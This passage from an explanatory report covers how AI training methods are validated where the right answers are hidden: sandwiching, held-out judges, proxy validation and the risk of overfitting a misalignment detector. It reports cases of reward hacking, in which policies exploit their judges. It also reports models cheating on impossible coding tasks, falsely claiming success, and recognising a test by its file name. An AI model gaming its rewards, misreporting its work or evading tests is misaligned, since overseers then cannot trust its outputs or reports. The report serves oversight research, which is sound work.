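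That mistake shows how training on checkable tasks can fail to carry over to other work. The model could write and run the experiment, which resembles the work it practises in training, but it didn't check whether its own settings had caused the surprising result. Programming exercises with a fixed set of tests seldom require that check.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with six models. None of them, including the two that top Epoch AI's own index of model capabilities, met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason for caution in using them as judges.

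OpenAI measured how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, covers work inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives some of its estimates:

| Tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

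Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A program can test much of that code, so real work can be difficult even when its output can be checked. It may depend on a large existing system or on unwritten requirements.

### Why the assessments differ

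Commentators draw different conclusions from results like these. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between models' performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In June 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord disputed an account of AI progress by Anthropic and argued that uncheckable tasks follow a lower curve. METR found improvement on both kinds of task. All of these can be true. Suppose models can complete checkable tasks of up to 8 hours and open-ended tasks of up to 2 hours, and both lengths double every four months. Models then improve on both kinds of task, but open-ended tasks stay on the lower curve and the gap in hours grows.

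| | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| In a year | 64 hours | 16 hours | 48 hours |

The curve for open-ended tasks is lower throughout, and the difference in hours grows eightfold. But models improve at the same relative rate on both kinds of task, and they reach any given length on open-ended tasks eight months after they reach it on checkable ones. If the relative rates are equal, the lack of a check causes a constant delay. If models improve more slowly on open-ended tasks, the delay gets longer, and if their progress on those tasks levels off, training on mathematics and code will never be enough.

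The choice of measure matters as much as the curve. Epoch AI's employee standard works like a pass mark, so a model that rises from meeting 40% of the criteria to 80% still fails every task, and whoever uses its work still has to find and fix the mistakes. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* similarly tested 12 models spanning three years on a single task, reproducing a piece of research, and found that a pass-or-fail verdict made steady progress look like a sudden jump. The earliest attempts were so poor that there would have been nothing to grade, so the task would have looked unverifiable at the time.

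A pass mark is the right measure for deciding whether to hand over a job, and partial scores are better for forecasting. Neither measure yet shows which way the lower curve will go. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The open-ended tests are new and small, and their results depend on graders whose standards may shift.

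These tests also can't show how much of the improvement carried over from mathematics and code, because developers train the same models on rubrics, human preferences and examples of professional work, and change the pre-training data. A direct test would start with two copies of one model, give only one of them extra training on mathematics and code, and have experts compare their open-ended work without knowing which copy wrote it.

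## Testing a training method where the truth is hidden

When no expert can judge a model's work, a developer can't directly measure whether a training method has improved it. Leike calls this one of the big problems in testing ideas for supervising AI on hard tasks. Researchers instead test the method on another task, where somebody knows the right answers but keeps them from everyone who takes part in the training.

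### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, an experiment for a model that may be better at a task than one group of people and worse than another. The less able group tries to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then assess the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get a model to give sound medical advice without asking a doctor or reading a medical book. Doctors would assess the advice only at the end.

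The non-experts are in much the same position as people supervising a model that surpasses every expert, because they have to decide when to trust the model and nobody can tell them whether they are right. In the experiment, though, the doctors find the mistakes before they affect a patient.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) divides such research into two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are satisfied, and experts then compare it with a model trained under their own supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers improve the method and repeat the experiment. The researchers want a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because they cannot run the outer loop on a task that no expert can judge.

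Their own experiment was simpler because they didn't train the model and used answer keys in place of experts. People chatted with a 52-billion-parameter assistant while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from specialist exams. Others were about stories of around 5,000 words, which people couldn't read in the five minutes allowed.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
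| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote among people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than both the model alone and people alone. They closed 40% of the gap between the model's best score and the estimated expert score on the exam questions, and 37% on the stories. They learned to ask for quotations they could look up, and to restart the conversation and ask again when they doubted an answer.

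They were also overconfident, which nobody would have discovered on a task whose answers can't be checked. When the group's vote had 99% confidence, it was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

The experiment was also easier than real supervision because the participants saw the right answer after every question and could learn which tactics worked. Bowman and colleagues excluded two of the ten participants because they did better alone than the model did. Sandwiching requires a model that outperforms the unaided participants, but the exclusion may have removed people whom the model wouldn't have helped.

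Researchers care about such results because a method that raises non-experts to the level of experts might also let experts get reliable work that is better than their own, as the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains. But the two steps may differ. Experts have written down much of what non-experts lack, so the model could learn it in pre-training, but nobody has written down what the experts lack. Multiple-choice questions are also common on the web, and Bowman and colleagues point out that their model had in effect practised the task.

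### Letting models play the people

Many experiments with debate and weak labels, such as those by Kenton and colleagues and Burns and colleagues, are cheaper versions of sandwiching. A weaker model stands in for the non-expert and hidden answers stand in for the expert, so the task must have known answers.

For tasks without an answer key, a stronger model can stand in for the expert. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used this design to study how much expert feedback training needs. In one experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI alignment experiments, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. In both, the everyday judge was a copy of the model being trained.

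To find the ceiling, Ye and Benton trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. The expert's score rose by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. They then measured how much of this gain they could get by training with other judges.

| Judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the policy | 8% | 39% |
| Copy with a rubric based on expert feedback | up to 35% | about 35% |
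| Copy fine-tuned on expert feedback | 80–100% | 100% |

The fine-tuned judges needed far less expert input. For the plans, they recovered the whole gap with a tenth of the gradings. The expert's written comments mattered a lot. For stories, the policy took fewer than 200 steps to begin exploiting a judge trained only on the expert's numerical scores.

Recovering 100% means that Claude Opus 4.5, the expert, scored the policy's plans as highly as those of a policy trained on its scores. People might have ranked the plans differently. The expert also had weaknesses, since longer training on its scores made the outputs nearly all the same. Ye and Benton chose by hand where to stop those runs, so the 100% mark depends partly on their judgement.

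### Judges that training never uses

A developer can also grade the policy's outputs with a second judge that has no influence on the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues describe a judge's score in a way that helps explain what this can reveal:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking raises the bias instead of the quality. If two judges score the same outputs and the noise averages out, subtracting one score from the other removes the true quality:

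training judge's score − held-out judge's score = training judge's bias − held-out judge's bias

The difference therefore shows only the biases the judges don't share. If both overrate a confident tone by the same amount, a policy can learn to sound confident without increasing the difference.

In their work on rubric dropout, Yang, Guo and colleagues used a held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that cost twenty times as much as the training judge. In ordinary training on medical questions, the scores from both judges rose until about step 240. The held-out judge's score then fell while the training judge's rose to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points.

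Yang, Guo and colleagues track how the gap changes and ignore its size. A held-out judge that is always ten points too strict lowers its whole curve by ten points, but this can't make the curve turn downwards. A bias whose effect changes with the policy could do so. For example, if Claude Sonnet gave long answers lower scores and the policy's answers grew longer, the policy's score would fall even if the advice stayed just as good. They acknowledge this, so they also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited and how the policy's writing changed. Both pointed to formulaic answers rather than a fault in the held-out judge.

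The held-out judge should come from a different family of models than the training judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training made medical answers worse by both judges' scores, but the judge related to the training judge measured a smaller loss than the unrelated one. The related judge passed answers that the unrelated one failed on about a quarter of the doctors' criteria before training and on nearly half afterward. Mahmoud and colleagues guarded against this by drawing their reference panel from three model families.

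Hiding the training rubric from the held-out judges also helps. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) had two unrelated models rate answers from 1 to 10 without seeing the rubric. But the models did see a reference answer, which the hardest tasks don't have.

### Proxy validation

A procedure called *proxy validation* combines these ideas. A developer judges a training method by its results on stand-in tasks and on measures kept out of training, and only then uses it on the real task.

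Suppose a charity wants to train a model to recommend which malaria research to fund. Nobody can say which proposals are best, so the charity needs to test its training method on stand-in tasks that are hard in the same way. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) suggest two sources of such tasks in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. One is work that specialists can judge but non-specialists can't. The charity's staff could supervise a model that reviews the statistics in proposals, while statisticians withhold the correct verdicts. The other is research completed after the model's training data ends. The model could assess the original proposals for trials that have since finished, while the charity keeps the results hidden.

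A stand-in can resemble the real task and still be a poor guide. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, a developer wants a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest, and trains it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't reliably measure honesty, the model may learn to predict their results very well without learning to design a better test. The charity has a related problem, because trial results exist only for proposals that somebody funded.

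Before training starts, the charity decides which measures to reserve for testing. It might use a model judge that is cheap to run for the reward, and reserve an unrelated model, the statisticians' verdicts and the trial results.

The charity then plants flaws in sound proposals. For example, it could change the sample size so that the trial can't detect the effect it is meant to measure, and check whether the judge's score falls. The test also needs a control, such as a rewording that keeps the meaning the same. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited medical answers in this way, rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, while recommending an unnecessary, high-risk medical test moved it by only 0.3 points. The reward therefore did nothing to discourage bad advice of that kind.

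Another useful test is to give a model an impossible programming task. Any claim of success must be false, so nobody needs to judge the quality of the code. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests of this kind, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

On each stand-in, the charity also trains a copy of the model on the hidden truth. The copy's performance is the ceiling for calculating performance gap recovered (PGR). If the copy hardly improves either, the task may be too hard for the model or the training recipe may be at fault, and the charity learns little about the judge from the experiment.

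During training, the charity regularly compares the reward with the reserved measures. If the two diverge, it stops training and goes back to an earlier version of the policy. When Ye and Benton trained policies on the unaided judge's scores, they checked every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last version before the expert's score fell. They found over-optimisation hard to reverse. These checks can require a lot of grading. In their experiments with rewritten judging instructions, they used most of the expert's gradings to track over-optimisation and choose between judges.

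*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an arithmetic experiment without such checks, in which a small model learned to copy suggested answers instead of working them out. Its score from a learned reward rose to 0.959 while its accuracy fell from a peak of 81.8% to 31.8%. In two of the three runs, the model performed best before training.

The same experiment shows that a few true checks can also help in training. When the researchers checked about 5% of the answers and used the results to correct the reward's errors, accuracy reached 98.1%, compared with 98.2% when they checked every answer. Checking 5% took 1,288 checks instead of 25,600, although building the learned reward had needed another 4,096. Simply mixing the same share of checked answers in with the others left accuracy at 32.0%. A developer with few true checks therefore has to decide how to divide them between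 training and testing.

### What a passed test is worth

A method that passes every test may still be flawed. Suppose that 20% of the methods a lab tries are flawed, and that its test passes 90% of sound methods and 40% of flawed ones. Of 100 methods, 72 of the 80 sound ones pass, and so do 8 of the 20 flawed ones:

chance that a method which passed is flawed = 8 / (72 + 8) = 10%

The test has halved the risk. What happens next depends on how the lab responds when a method fails.

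The post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that when a model fails a test for misalignment, the lab should discard it and train a new one using a different idea. In the post's example, only 10% of the lab's ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that really has the aims its developers intended. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a tiny change is enough to make any misaligned model pass. If the lab keeps trying new ideas at random until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. This takes between five and six training runs on average.

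If the lab instead makes passing the test part of the reward, the chance would probably stay near 10%, according to the post, because training will probably find the tiny change. The post illustrates this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate a phrase, and the first person who can do it probably speaks French. Bob puts the phrase on a poster beforehand, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and takes the money.

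This is a good argument for keeping some measures out of training, but it depends on every new attempt being independent of the last. Labs more often adjust a method that failed and test it again. Suppose the lab tries five variants of a flawed method. None of them removes the flaw, and each has an independent 40% chance of passing:

chance that at least one variant passes = 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

A sound method is almost certain to pass at least once in five attempts. Of 100 methods, about 80 sound ones and 18 flawed ones would therefore pass, so a method that passed would have a 19% chance of being flawed, barely below the 20% the lab started with. The training algorithm had no access to the test, but the researchers made choices based on its results, which made the test less informative.

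| What the lab does when a method fails | Chance that a method which passes is flawed |
|---|---|
| Drops it and tries an unrelated idea | 10% |
| Tests up to five variants of it | 19% |
| Tests up to five variants, then gives the winner one new, independent test | 9% |

A lab can recover most of the reliability lost to repeated testing by holding back one measure and using it only once, after making all its choices. This matters more in automated research, because AI agents can try variants much faster than people can. Anthropic's automated researchers found a method that scored well on chat data but made the student model worse at programming.

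The post concedes that researchers usually let earlier results guide what they try next, which can overfit a validation measure, though in practice much less than training on it does. It also concedes that a reserved test can't make up for poor ideas. If only 1% of ideas work, and sound models are only twice as likely as unsound ones to pass, then passing raises the chance that an idea works to about 2%. A reader added that the ideas may succeed or fail together. If they all share one flaw, switching to a new idea is no better than trying another variant of the old one.

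Adding more stand-in tasks helps only if they can fail for different reasons. With three independent tests like the lab's, a method that passes all of them has about a 2% chance of being flawed. If the three tests rely on the same mistaken assumption and always give the same result, the chance is still 10%. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a serious danger for safety research. Ten papers might each suggest that a model is safe, but all depend on one theory of how models behave.

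*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, rejects the sharp division between training measures and validation measures. It points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of what a developer wants, and that some are more useful in training while others are more useful held out for validation. The arithmetic experiment supports this view, since true checks helped a lot in training. A check that is hard to fool can safely supply part of the reward, but a measure that the policy could satisfy with a simple trick is more useful for validation.

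### How closely the stand-ins match the real task

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish *fuzzy* tasks, which have no clear criteria for success, from *hard-to-supervise* tasks, which people systematically misjudge. They count ordinary writing as fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people can usually tell whether they like a story.

Most experiments include one of these difficulties without the other. In the debate experiments on mathematics, a weak judge struggled to check the solutions, but every problem had a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that training may go differently where correctness is ambiguous or depends on people's values. Ye and Benton used short stories, which have no single right answer, but many people could have judged them. A method could pass both tests and still fail on research strategy, which is both fuzzy and hard to supervise. Tests that use hidden results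 from completed research come closer to combining the two difficulties, but experts may disagree about what the results mean. A ceiling based on one expert's view would then be wrong according to another.

Using models in place of people creates a further mismatch. Ye and Benton's everyday judge was a copy of the policy, so it probably missed many of the same things the policy did. Human judges have different weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues expect models to make mistakes that people don't think to look for, such as naming the file for a secret test of a model's behaviour "scheming_test.py", which lets the tested model recognise the test. An experiment with a model as judge shows which mistakes that model misses, so a developer who plans to use human judges needs at least a small test with real people.

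Judges can also become outdated. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three open models, each in three ways, to pick the correct one of two solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The training solutions came mostly from older models, which solved 17–26% of the problems. All nine judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on solutions from mostly newer models, which solved 42–50%.

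Old training data explains at least part of the loss, because judges trained on the better models' solutions did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on them than the outdated judges did. The better models' mistakes may also have been harder to spot. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training than on new solutions to familiar questions, by up to 10.2 points.

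These judges were fairly small and had specialised training, and a general-purpose model's accuracy may change differently as the models it judges improve. A judge can also become less accurate within a single training run, as the policy changes. Singh and colleagues found that further training on stronger models' solutions recovered much of the lost accuracy. An answer key supplied the labels for this training in mathematics, but for business strategy or research plans, someone would first have to work out which of the newer model's answers were right.
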